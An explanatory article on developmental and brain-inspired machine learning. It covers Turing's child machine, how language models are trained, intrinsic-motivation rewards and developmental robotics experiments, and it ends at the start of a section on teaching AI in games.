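# Developmental and brain-inspired machine learning: AI that learns through interaction

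## How AI systems are trained now, and what learning through interaction means

Developmental and brain-inspired machine learning is a group of proposals for building AI systems that learn somewhat as children and animals do, by acting, exploring, taking instruction and continuing to learn for as long as they run. Developers of most AI systems today instead gather a very large collection of text, images or other data, fit a model to it, and release a product that learns little or nothing more from use. The proposals draw on infant psychology, neuroscience and the study of trial-and-error learning, and their supporters disagree about what such a collection leaves out.

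### Turing's child machine

The idea is about as old as AI research. Turing (1950) introduced the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and ended the paper by asking how to build a machine that could pass it. He doubted that the program would need more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He thought a faster method was worth looking for.

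Turing wrote that an adult mind has three sources: its initial state at birth, the education it receives, and other experience that nobody would describe as education. So instead of simulating an adult's mind, a programmer could simulate a child's and educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", in which case the programming would be easy and the teaching would take about as much work as it does for a human child. He accepted that opinions might vary on how much to build in, and that one could include a complete system of logical inference. In present terms, this is a question about innate priors, meaning the structure, knowledge or drives that a learner has before any experience.

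Turing did not expect the first child machine to work. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that will fix it.

Turing considered teaching the machine through rewards and punishments. It would tend to repeat what it did shortly before a reward and avoid repeating what it did shortly before a punishment. He built a small machine on this principle and taught it a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also saw that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, the pupil cannot receive more bits of information than there are rewards and punishments. This limit still applies, since a judgment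 of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders.

Turing added that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Programmers of his day aimed instead for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) take up Turing's proposal to argue for instilling values during training. They point out that his remark fits today's neural networks, whose internal representations people only partly understand. Those networks were not brought up like children, so the opacity seems to come with learning in general.

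### The standard training pipeline

Today's language models do begin with something like Turing's blank sheets, a network whose parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) start at random values. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next.

Developers first collect text from web crawls, books, Wikipedia and code. They then strip out menus and boilerplate, remove duplicates so that the model does not memorise them, filter out toxic material, and give extra weight to sources they trust. The filters make mistakes, and can remove harmless text in African American English. The remaining text often amounts to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

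Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is called self-supervised learning because the text itself provides the correct answers, so no human has to label it. Whatever the model predicts, it receives the true token as input for the next step, so its mistakes never change what it reads. Pretraining is therefore a pure form of static training, which means fitting a model to a dataset that the model's own actions do not affect. Developers do often arrange the data in a curriculum, an idea borrowed from human schooling, with general web text early and harder mathematics and code later.

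The amount of training data is large even by the standards of a few years ago. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The smaller model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more from text chosen for science and reasoning. Its developers published the weights from every major stage.

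A model at this point can continue a text but is not yet much use for answering questions. Post-training changes that, usually in several steps:

- In supervised finetuning, the model trains on example instructions with good answers, still by prediction.
- In preference tuning, developers commonly train a separate reward model to imitate human judgments of answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.
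- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a mathematical or programming problem, a program checks them, and the update makes the successful kind of attempt more likely.

DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, each by finetuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the experts.

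Finally the developer releases the model, and its weights stop changing. A user can still put a few examples in the prompt and get answers that follow their pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and as van Duijn and colleagues note, it changes no parameters. Software around the model can also store notes and feed them back in later. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose an architecture that joins observation with action. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", which is right about the weights but too strong if picking up a pattern from a prompt counts as learning. Their larger complaint is that the learning that does happen depends on engineers, who choose the data, the order of the stages and the objective for each, and must build a new model when the old one no longer fits.

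### Two objectives and a ball

Suppose a developer wants a machine to learn about a ball. One method is to collect a thousand short videos of balls rolling across floors and have the machine predict how each clip continues. Dupoux and colleagues write the general form of such learning as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

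Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the data, the collection of videos, and $x$ is one clip drawn from it. The model $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives $x_{\text{in}}$, say the first second of the clip, and predicts $x_{\text{tar}}$, the next frame. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the prediction gets worse. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over clips, and $\arg\min$ picks out the weights, $\theta^*$, that make this average smallest. For a language model, $x_{\text{in}}$ is the preceding text, $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the next token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

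The other method is to give the machine an arm, put a box on the floor, and reward it whenever the ball ends up in the box. This is reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big], \qquad r_t = r(s_t, a_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

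Here $t$ is the time step, and $T$ is the last one. The state $s_t$ is where the ball is and how fast it is moving, and the action $a_t$ is a push. The reward at each step, $r_t$, comes from the reward function $r$, which gives 1 when the ball goes in and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks a push in each state, and $M$ is how the world's next state depends on the present state and the push. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy, where $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over everything that might happen when the machine follows it.

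The important difference is that adjusting $\pi$ changes the data being averaged over, whereas adjusting $\theta$ changes the predictions and leaves the thousand videos as they were. A change in $\pi$ changes the pushes, which changes where the ball goes and therefore what the machine experiences next.

Acting can greatly help a machine tell cause from correlation. If a lamp stands behind the person in every training video, the shadow of a hand reaches the ball just before the hand does, and a model can predict the videos well by treating the shadow as the thing that moves the ball. A machine with an arm can cast its shadow on the ball without touching it and observe that the ball doesn't move. Dupoux and colleagues list the difficulty of separating cause from correlation among the weaknesses of learning from observation, along with the lack of any built-in way to decide which data to get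 next. But a machine that pushes at random from across the room will miss a box nearly every time, and without rewards it has nothing to improve on. They call learning from action notoriously inefficient in the number of trials it needs, and note that it depends on a well-specified reward function, which real settings rarely supply.

The training objective is separate from the source of the data. A machine could push a ball around, film the results, and then minimise prediction error on its own film, without any reward. It would be learning a world model, which predicts what happens next given an action. This is also learning through interaction, which here means any learning from data that the system's own actions, questions or answers help to produce.

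### The gap in words

Much of the interest in childlike learning comes from one comparison. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, extrapolate from earlier measurements by Gilkerson and others that a child meets between $10^8$ and $10^9$ words by age 13. They put the training data of a modern large language model at about $10^{13}$. Dividing gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{10^9} = 10^4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10^{13}}{10^8} = 10^5,$$

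so the model gets between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times as many words.

The upper ratio is probably about right for words heard. A child who heard $10^9$ words in thirteen years, or about 4,750 days, would hear some 210,000 a day, which at 150 words a minute is more than 23 hours of unbroken speech. The lower estimate of $10^8$ words works out at about two hours and twenty minutes a day, which seems plausible. Recent models have not closed the gap. Even at two tokens to a word, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to more than $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ words.

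The comparison counts only words, though. A toddler who hears "ball" often has one in view or in hand, and can drop it and see whether an adult says the word again. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) quotes the organisers of a yearly competition on small-data language models, who name sight and other senses, interaction with other people, and innate linguistic biases as possible reasons why children need so few words. Evolution's contribution is the hardest of these to measure. A newborn's brain is the product of a very long process of selection, whereas a language model starts from random numbers, so it may need some of its ten trillion words to learn what evolution gave the child. The model also ends up with abilities that no 13-year-old has, such as drafting contracts in twenty languages. The ratio is good evidence that learning a language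 can take far fewer words than current models get, but weak evidence about which part of childhood makes that possible.

### Three separate claims

People who say that AI should learn like a child may mean that it should learn from the kind of data a child gets, that it should learn by acting, or that it should never stop learning. These claims are independent, so evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

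The claim about data concerns only what goes into the dataset, and the competition just mentioned, BabyLM, is built on it. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets this year's limit at 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller track. The organisers supply a 100-million-word text dataset, of which 28.4 million words are speech to children. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversation and an encyclopedia in simple English, so the dataset is childlike more in its size than in its content. (An earlier version contained more hateful sentences than the data behind some larger models, and the organisers cleaned it.) The models in *Baby Scale* (2026) learn from something closer to real childhood, transcripts of videos of individual children aged 6 to 36 months. Even so, these models only predict the words in a file, without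 acting as the children in the videos did.

Learning through interaction does not require childlike data. For example, a model that practises university mathematics against an automatic checker is learning through interaction. In Gul and colleagues' competition, interaction is optional. Entrants may train their model with the help of a second model that comments on or scores what the first one writes, within the same word limits.

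Continual learning, which means learning new things after release without losing the old, can happen without interaction. For example, a company could update a model every night on the day's newspapers, and the model would never act. A system can also learn through interaction and then stop learning. A company could raise a robot for a year through play and instruction, freeze it, and sell copies. Dupoux and colleagues argue that systems should keep learning because life after release always contains rare situations and keeps changing, so no fixed dataset covers it, however large. A practical advantage of freezing a model is that people use the same version that testers examined.

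The two camps are closer on the claim about acting than their slogans suggest, because current language models already get some interaction in post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the open Olmo 3 models, describes this process. One set of processors runs the model to produce attempts at problems, another computes updates from those attempts, and producing the attempts takes most of the time and energy. The developers dropped problems that the model already solved too often to learn from. The camps still disagree about how much interaction a system should get, how early it should start, and whether it should continue after release.

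How early interaction starts is partly a matter of convention. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) puts collected data and data that the model generates under one formulation, so developers can vary the mixture and its timing without a separate algorithm for each stage. But a model may need some pretraining before it can benefit from a teacher, though Turing's pupil would have had one from the beginning. Mayer Martins and colleagues had small models write stories for a teacher model to score, and started this feedback after different amounts of pretraining. The model pretrained on only 20 million words scored close to zero both before and after the feedback, while those pretrained on 90 and 200 million gained the most. The experiment covered one task, with scores as the only feedback.

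Learning after release has changed least in current practice. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, in which a model would keep updating as data arrive, only among "future paradigms" that its design might help researchers explore. What a frozen model says to its users may still help train a later model, but this process is slower and depends on someone putting the conversations in a dataset. For example, developers can finetune other models on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

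## The case for modelling AI on infant development

Turing left open what a child machine should contain at the start, and what would make it learn without a teacher to reward or instruct it. Researchers in developmental robotics, a field that took shape around 2000, look to infants for answers. They hold that a baby begins with a body, a few abilities and a drive to explore, and that each skill the baby gains helps it learn the next. They expect an AI that develops this way to understand words like "push" and "heavy" better than one trained on text, because it will have pushed heavy objects before learning the words.

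### Skills that build on skills

Juyang Weng and six colleagues gave an early account of the idea in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (*Science*, 2001). They observed that robot builders usually choose a task, work out how to represent it themselves, and then program or train a machine to do it. They proposed instead a developmental program that would do for a robot roughly what genes do for an animal. Its author would not know which tasks the robot would face, so the program could not be specific to any of them. The robot would learn continuously through its own sensors and motors while people taught it much as they teach a child. Because the proposal combines childlike data, learning by acting and continuous learning, it would be hard to tell which of these was responsible if such a robot did badly.

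*The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), by the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser, draws six lessons for AI from babies. An AI should learn through several senses, learn in small steps, have a body in a physical world, explore, learn among other people, and learn a language. The lesson about the senses describes a kind of self-supervised learning. A baby who shakes a rattle sees, feels and hears the same movement at once, so what it feels can serve as the correct answer for what it should see. The lesson about small steps is that each new skill changes the data the baby learns from. For example, a baby who learns to crawl starts to encounter stairs, cupboards and adults saying "no".

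Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, turned these ideas into a research plan. They sort abilities, or "competences", by where they come from. Innate competences come from evolution, self-developed ones from a person's own experiments with the world, and socially developed ones from other people, through teaching, imitation or reading. In one of their examples, a two-year-old sees his father at a closet door with his arms full of packages, leaves his blocks and opens the door. To do this, the boy has to know that his father wants to put the packages in the closet, needs both hands to hold them, and will drop some if he reaches for the handle. Two years earlier, the boy could not tell his father from a shadow on the wall. Stefik and Price complain that most AI research aims directly at adult abilities and skips the steps children take to reach them.

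Stefik and Price blame this for some strange mistakes. An image captioner from Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford described a bronze statue in a Spanish plaza as a man riding a horse down a street. They point out that people who have played with toy animals know that a live horse would not stand still on a pedestal. But the captioner dates from 2015, and models trained on static data now routinely recognise statues, so the mistake doesn't show that a machine has to handle a toy horse to avoid it.

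A robot childhood would be slow and expensive, but it would need to happen only once. Stefik and Price suggest copying the memory of a robot that has grown up into new robots, which could then learn their particular jobs. They warn that identical machines would also share the same security weaknesses.

Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human learning with computational models at MIT, made a broader case at a symposium that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported on in November 2025. He said that today's AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", whereas people are intelligent from the beginning, first about simple things and then about increasingly complex ones. He wants machines to start with basic models of the world, learn through interaction, and come to language later. His MIT colleague Jacob Andreas argued that language models have the order backwards, because they begin with text,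 which people produce only after years of other learning. Tenenbaum's example of a gap was a model that misread a distorted word his audience could read easily. Such examples soon go out of date, but his argument is about the order of learning, and a machine could pass every such test after learning in the wrong order. Supporters of this view therefore need to show what learning in the right order improves.

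On the podcast Mindscape, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted children, who explore, with adults, who exploit what they know or think they know. Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, tells three stories about intelligence, of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. A golem is a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, gets out of control. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik thinks this is the wrong story about current systems. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Gopnik compares the villagers to the people who wrote a language model's training text and rated its answers. She therefore classes language models with writing and libraries, as a "cultural technology" for passing on what people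 have already found out. She also discussed this idea in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). It describes pretraining well, but it is a worse description of a model that practises mathematics against an automatic checker, because such a model can reach solutions that nobody wrote down for it.

### How much an infant starts with

Researchers who think AI should develop like a child disagree about what children are born with. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, argues for core knowledge, a small set of innate systems that people share with many other animals and that learning extends. These systems cover objects, places, number, shapes, agents (things that act for a purpose) and social partners. The object system, for example, represents the world as containing solid, bounded things that continue to exist when hidden.

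Much of the evidence comes from violation-of-expectation experiments. A researcher shows an infant an event that seems to break a physical rule, such as a solid object passing through a wall, and measures how long the infant looks and whether the pupils widen. Infants react to many such events well before they can talk or competently search for a hidden toy. But an infant of several months has already spent that time looking and touching, so a reaction at that age shows that the knowledge comes early but doesn't establish that it is innate. Stefik and Price describe eye-tracking experiments in which dogs also seem to expect objects to move on contact. They take this as a sign that dogs and children learn physics in much the same way, though a believer in core knowledge could argue that both inherited the expectation from a common ancestor.

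Smith and others give more weight to general learning in a particular body and surroundings. She and the roboticist Angelo Cangelosi worked with iCub, a humanoid robot about three feet tall that comes with no preprogrammed functions. Scientific American's *Intelligent Machines That Learn Like Children* describes a 2015 experiment in which they gave the robot a neural network that could learn simple associations. They showed it a ball or a cup on its left or right, so that it had to turn its head that way to look, and then named the object. The robot learned the names better when each object always appeared on the same side. Toddlers of 16 months showed a similar pattern. Both findings can be explained without a special faculty for learning words, because the learner can associate each word with a posture.

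Cangelosi's group also found that robots which learned to count on their fingers represented numbers more accurately than robots which learned only the number words. In other experiments, an iCub that had learned to push a toy truck often finished the job when a person tried and failed. The robot had a drive to reduce its prediction errors, and moving the truck to where it predicted the truck would be reduced them. It had not been programmed to help. The roboticist Yukie Nagai suggests that helping in infants may begin in the same way. These results show that general learning is enough for a robot to acquire some small skills. They leave open whether babies learn those skills the same way, and only the experiment on words and posture tested children as well as the robot.

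For engineers, the disagreement is about what knowledge to build into a system. A team led by Vikash Mansinghka at MIT built in a good deal for a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA asked for machines with an infant's common sense. Part of the team's system uses Bayesian inverse planning, which starts with a model of how an agent with a goal would plan its movements and works backwards from the observed movements to the goals that best explain them. If a figure goes around a wall to reach a ball, the system can infer that the figure wants the ball and predict that it will take a straight path once the wall is gone. The system, which also includes a neural network for judging what others think and want, succeeded on 98 percent of a series of tasks based on infant development. But its designers supplied the notion of a goal, so the score is evidence that core knowledge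 is useful, but not much evidence about where infants get it.

Few people believe that knowledge is either all innate or all learned. Gopnik and her co-authors wrote in *The Scientist in the Crib* (1999) that babies are born knowing a great deal, that they learn more, and that evolution has designed adults to teach them. Even a robot that starts "from scratch" has a lot built in, because someone chose its sensors, network structure and rewards.

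### Rewards for curiosity

Laura Schulz, who runs an early childhood laboratory at MIT, told the symposium that nobody has ever asked a toddler to put clothespins on a cat. Most of what young children do has no external reward of the kind that reinforcement learning needs. Developmental roboticists therefore use intrinsic motivation, a reward that the learner generates itself. It usually adds to whatever reward the task provides:

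$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \eta\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task. The question is what $r_t^{\text{int}}$ should be.

Suppose the robot has a world model that predicts what its $d$ sensors will read next. Its prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted readings $\hat{s}$ and the actual ones $s$:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\hat{s}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\big)^2$$

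The simplest way to make a robot curious is to reward it with the error itself, so that it goes wherever its predictions are bad. The alternative is to reward learning progress, the fall in error over time:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = e_t \quad \text{(error reward)} \qquad\qquad r_t^{\text{int}} = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t) \quad \text{(progress reward)}$$

Here $\bar{e}(t)$ is the average error over the robot's recent attempts at one activity, and $\bar{e}(t-\tau)$ is the same average $\tau$ steps earlier.

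The two rewards can lead to very different behaviour. For example, the robot might be in a room with a rattle it has mastered, a wind-up car it could learn to predict, and a screen whose pixels each turn black or white at random. In this example, readings run from 0 to 1, and the robot has spent two sessions with each object.

| | Average error, session 1 | Average error, session 2 | Error reward now | Progress reward now |
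|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle (mastered) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Wind-up car (learnable) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Screen (random noise) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The error on the screen can never fall below 0.25. If the robot predicts a value $p$ for a pixel that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 = \big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4},$$

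which is smallest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals one quarter.

Both rewards send the robot to the car for the third session. Say that each session halves the car's error, so it is now 0.16. A robot with the error reward can get 0.25 from the screen, so it goes there for the fourth session. The screen pays 0.25 again, and will do so forever. The robot never returns to the car, which it has only partly learned. With the progress reward, the third session with the car earned 0.16 and later ones earn 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, while the screen and the rattle still offer nothing. The robot stays with the car until there is little left to learn, and is then free to look for something else. (Avoiding noise does not make curiosity safe, since a robot may also learn a lot by breaking things.)

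The progress reward works only if the robot compares errors from the same activity. If it always compared its latest error with the one before, turning from the screen to the rattle would look like a fall from 0.25 to 0.01, and the robot could collect 0.24 over and over by looking back and forth. It therefore needs a separate record of errors for each activity, and some way of deciding what counts as one activity. Chance fluctuations can also look like progress if the averages cover too few attempts. An activity that is still too hard shows no progress, so at first the robot cannot distinguish it from noise. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a roboticist at the French institute INRIA who has worked on progress rewards for two decades, expects a toddler to choose a toy car over a 100-piece jigsaw for a similar reason. The child will be ready for the jigsaw one day, so a learner of this kind has to retry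 such activities now and then.

It is unclear whether children follow any single formula. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, an open-ended game that resembles Minecraft. They measured the variety of situations each player visited, the average novelty of the changes the player observed, and the player's influence over the surroundings. All three measures correlated with progress in exploring the game, in children and adults alike. In children, variety and influence were more closely related to progress than novelty was. Variety rose quickly and levelled off, while influence kept growing. These correlations don't show that players were seeking influence, because anyone who gets further in such a game will have more influence over it.

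### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried a progress reward on a real robot in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They put a Sony AIBO, a small robot dog, on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. The AIBO could turn its head, strike with a leg and crouch to bite. Its sensors detected whether something was in view, in its mouth or swinging.

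The program grouped similar situations and actions into regions, and kept a separate predictor and record of errors for each. When a region had collected enough examples, the program split it in two so that examples with similar outcomes were together. The program therefore set the boundaries between activities itself. It usually chose the action for which it expected the most progress, but sometimes chose at random to discover new possibilities.

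The robot began by moving without any pattern, then spent periods on one kind of movement regardless of where the toys were. Later it directed its movements at the toys, and by the end it was biting the toy it could bite and striking the one it could strike. It had no set curriculum and received no reward for touching anything. Scientific American reports that such robots also learned to interact vocally with another robot. Oudeyer described the skills as a "side effect" of the robot's motivation to improve its predictions. Robots with the same program went through similar stages, but some explored more than others, and they learned different things.

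The experiment was small, with only a few movements and sensors, which its designers had chosen to suit the toys. A programmer could have written instructions for biting and hitting in much less time than it took to build the learning system. The result is interesting because the system progressed from simple activities to more demanding ones without anyone specifying the order. It was unclear whether the same would happen with hundreds of possible movements and a camera image instead of a few simple readings.

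### Curiosity and language in a simulated robot

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, have since tested whether curiosity helps a robot learn what words mean. *Science Advances* published their paper, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, in July 2026. They built a simulated robot that looks like a small truck crane, with two independent wheels, an arm with two joints, 16 touch sensors and a camera with only 16 by 16 pixels. In each trial, the robot gets a command such as "push left magenta dumbbell" and has 30 steps to carry it out in an arena with two objects. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

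The robot receives a reward for carrying out the command. A second signal, the "tutor-feedback voice", describes the goal the robot has just reached, even if it was the wrong one, using the same kind of sentence as the command. A robot that pushes the red cone by accident can therefore still learn what "push" and "red" refer to.

Curiosity in this robot means information gain, which differs from both the error reward and the progress reward. The robot's network has a set of internal variables, $z_t$, that describe the situation. Before each observation it assigns them a probability distribution $p$, and after the observation $o_t$ it has a revised one, $q$. The curiosity reward is the distance between them, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

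$$r_t^{\text{int}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, q(z_t \mid o_t, h_{t-1}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the network's memory of what came before. If $p$ and $q$ are bell curves with the same width and the observation moves the centre by one standard deviation, the reward is 0.5. If it moves the centre by two, the reward is 2. The robot picks actions that make the sum of this reward, the task reward and a bonus for varied movement high. Its world model is trained to make the same divergence small while still predicting well, so an experience earns less of this reward as the model learns from it.

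In principle, this reward should also fade in front of a screen of random noise. One random frame does not help predict the next, and the training penalises changes of belief that do not improve prediction. The arena contained no such screen, so the experiment did not test this.

After 60,000 rounds of training, robots that were curious about all their senses, including the feedback voice, succeeded on 85.1 percent of commands they had never practised. Robots without curiosity succeeded on 41 percent, and reached 80.8 percent after another 60,000 rounds. So curiosity roughly halved the training time but made little difference to the final success rate. The benefit was clearest on hard actions like pushing, according to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026). Halfway through training, the curious robots knocked objects over without being told to, which Theodore Tinker,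 the first author, compares to play.

The size of the vocabulary mattered more. In a version with four verbs, four colours and three shapes, or 48 commands in all, the curious robots again practised a third of the commands but succeeded on only 29 percent of the rest. A robot that has encountered "red" with many verbs and shapes has a better chance of working out what "red" contributes. Neuroscience News' *AI Mimics Toddler-Like Learning to Unlock Human Cognition* reported a similar result from an earlier study by the same group, in which a model controlling a robot arm learned a word better the more contexts it encountered the word in. That model learned from supervised examples, without curiosity, and its success on new combinations rose only from 57 to 71 percent as the vocabulary grew. Tinker and colleagues take this as a sign that curiosity is more powerful than supervision. But the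 two studies used different robots, tasks and numbers of commands, and the crane robot did nearly as well without curiosity when it had enough time.

Tinker and colleagues also swapped the meanings of two commands, so that the robot had to go near the green pole when told to watch the magenta pillar, and vice versa. Nine of ten robots learned the exceptions, then got worse at them, then recovered. Children do something similar when they say "went", later say "goed", and finally return to "went". At the end, success on the swapped commands averaged only 51 percent, ranging from 5 to 90 percent across robots.

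Tinker calls the result "a genuine understanding of language" in OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*. A more cautious description is that the robots can follow new combinations of 17 familiar words and phrases in one arena. They also needed 60,000 practice trials over 60 commands, or about a thousand per command, which is far more than a toddler needs to understand "push the red cone". Tinker and colleagues call the learning slow. They suggest that giving the robot some perceptual and motor skills in advance and starting with easier tasks could speed it up, though the robot would then be learning less from scratch.

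### Movement noise from infants

Babies wave their limbs about before they can direct them well, and copying how they do it may be useful even without any theory of curiosity. Reinforcement learning programs explore by adding random noise to their actions. This is usually white noise, in which each nudge is independent of the last, so the nudges tend to cancel out and the machine jitters near where it started. If the noise is correlated over time, one nudge to the left tends to follow another, and the machine travels further. The strength of the noise at frequency $f$ is given by $S(f) \propto f^{-\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more slow variation relative to fast variation. White noise has $\beta = 0$, "pink" noise $\beta = 1$ and "red" noise $\beta = 2$.

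López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, measured this exponent in babies. They used software to track the wrists and ankles of four infants lying on their backs, in videos from 19 sessions between the ages of 8 and 30 weeks. The exponent rose with age, from about 0.69 to 0.88. They then trained simulated machines with noise whose exponent rose similarly, from 0.7 at the start of training to 0.9 at the end.

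They tested this "baby noise" in 12 environments, including mazes and simulated walking, with two learning algorithms, for a total of 24 conditions. It had the best average score under both algorithms, but it was the best choice in only one of the 24 conditions. Its advantage was that it rarely did badly. With ten paired runs in each condition, it beat white noise 56 percent of the time, or in about 134 of 240 runs.

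Baby noise only narrowly outperformed the alternatives. With one algorithm, it averaged 0.21 on a standardised scale, against 0.19 for noise with a constant exponent of 0.75. With the other, it averaged 0.24, against 0.23 for ordinary white noise. Moderately correlated noise seems to be a sensible default, as earlier work without infant data had found. But there is little sign that the rise with age adds anything, and López and colleagues did not try a schedule that fell from 0.9 to 0.7, which would have been the most direct test.

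### What developmental robots have achieved

Even Stefik and Price, who support the approach, wrote in 2024 that the abilities of developmental AIs "do not surpass those of pre-toddler children". ITALK, a project on language learning in robots, stopped at a stage they compare to a child of about two. Later results do little to change this assessment. The OIST robot generalises well, but only in a very small world, and the MIT system judges scenes as an infant might but did not develop as an infant does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives developmental robotics about one page out of more than 300.

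Stefik and Price attribute the ceiling to what they call communication gaps. A child in a highchair points at a banana, checks whether a parent has noticed, and gets the banana. Well before it can talk, the child discovers that it can influence people by signalling to them. Once children can communicate, they can learn what others already know, and their progress speeds up. They have about 50 words at 18 months and more than a thousand at three years. But robots in developmental experiments have had no playmates to point things out to or to argue with about whose turn it was. They therefore had little reason to communicate, and without communication they could not acquire socially developed competences.

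Language models pose a difficulty for this explanation because they converse, read and write without ever having pointed at an object. The gaps are barriers only to a machine that has to learn communication through its own body from the beginning. Stefik and Price would answer that a language model doesn't track where its information came from or how reliable it is, which children learn to do by dealing with people who tease and mislead them. Even so, a designer could give a robot a pretrained language model and let it develop from there. The case for starting with nothing would then depend on showing that the slower route gives a better result.

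Other explanations are more practical. Scientific American's 2018 article mentions the brittle bodies and limited senses of most robots. It also quotes the roboticist Jun Tani, the senior author of the OIST study, who doubts that a robot can develop like a child unless somebody is willing to care for it like one. That care would take a lot of people's time, and Stefik and Price suggest robot nannies. The field's learning methods may also be too weak. If a robot needs a thousand trials to learn each command, a playmate would lose patience long before the robot learned to take turns. Stefik and Price call a general learning system for embodied machines a substantial challenge, with many open questions about how the human version works.

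Researchers can at least try giving robots playmates and tougher bodies. A "robot kindergarten" opened in Beijing in September 2026 (People's Daily Online, *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing*, 2026). The tactile-sensor company Tashan Technology set it up with Openmind, a team led by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. The robots wear touch-sensitive skin and learn by trial and error, whereas those in China's conventional training centres mostly imitate human movements. 陈 (2026) reported the next month in *机器人在北京上“幼儿园”* that the robots can reward themselves when their surroundings give no immediate feedback. The plan also includes an area where they would learn by watching one another and carry large objects together without human commands, which is close to what Stefik and Price say has been missing. The staff describe the project as exploratory, and its first phase aims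 only to have the robots stay active longer, suffer less damage and charge themselves.

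## Games in which an AI is taught by instruction

Teaching a robot the way a child learns is slow because robots break, practice happens in real time, and a person has to be there. Video games remove the first two difficulties, since a simulated robot costs nothing to replace and a developer can run a thousand copies of the game at once. The teacher's time is still scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to use it more efficiently. A teacher who can tell a learner what to do, show it how and correct its mistakes spares it from finding everything by trial and error. But the learner has to understand an instruction before the instruction can help, and much of the work on teaching in games has tried to teach that understanding.

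### Norns, neurons and tutors

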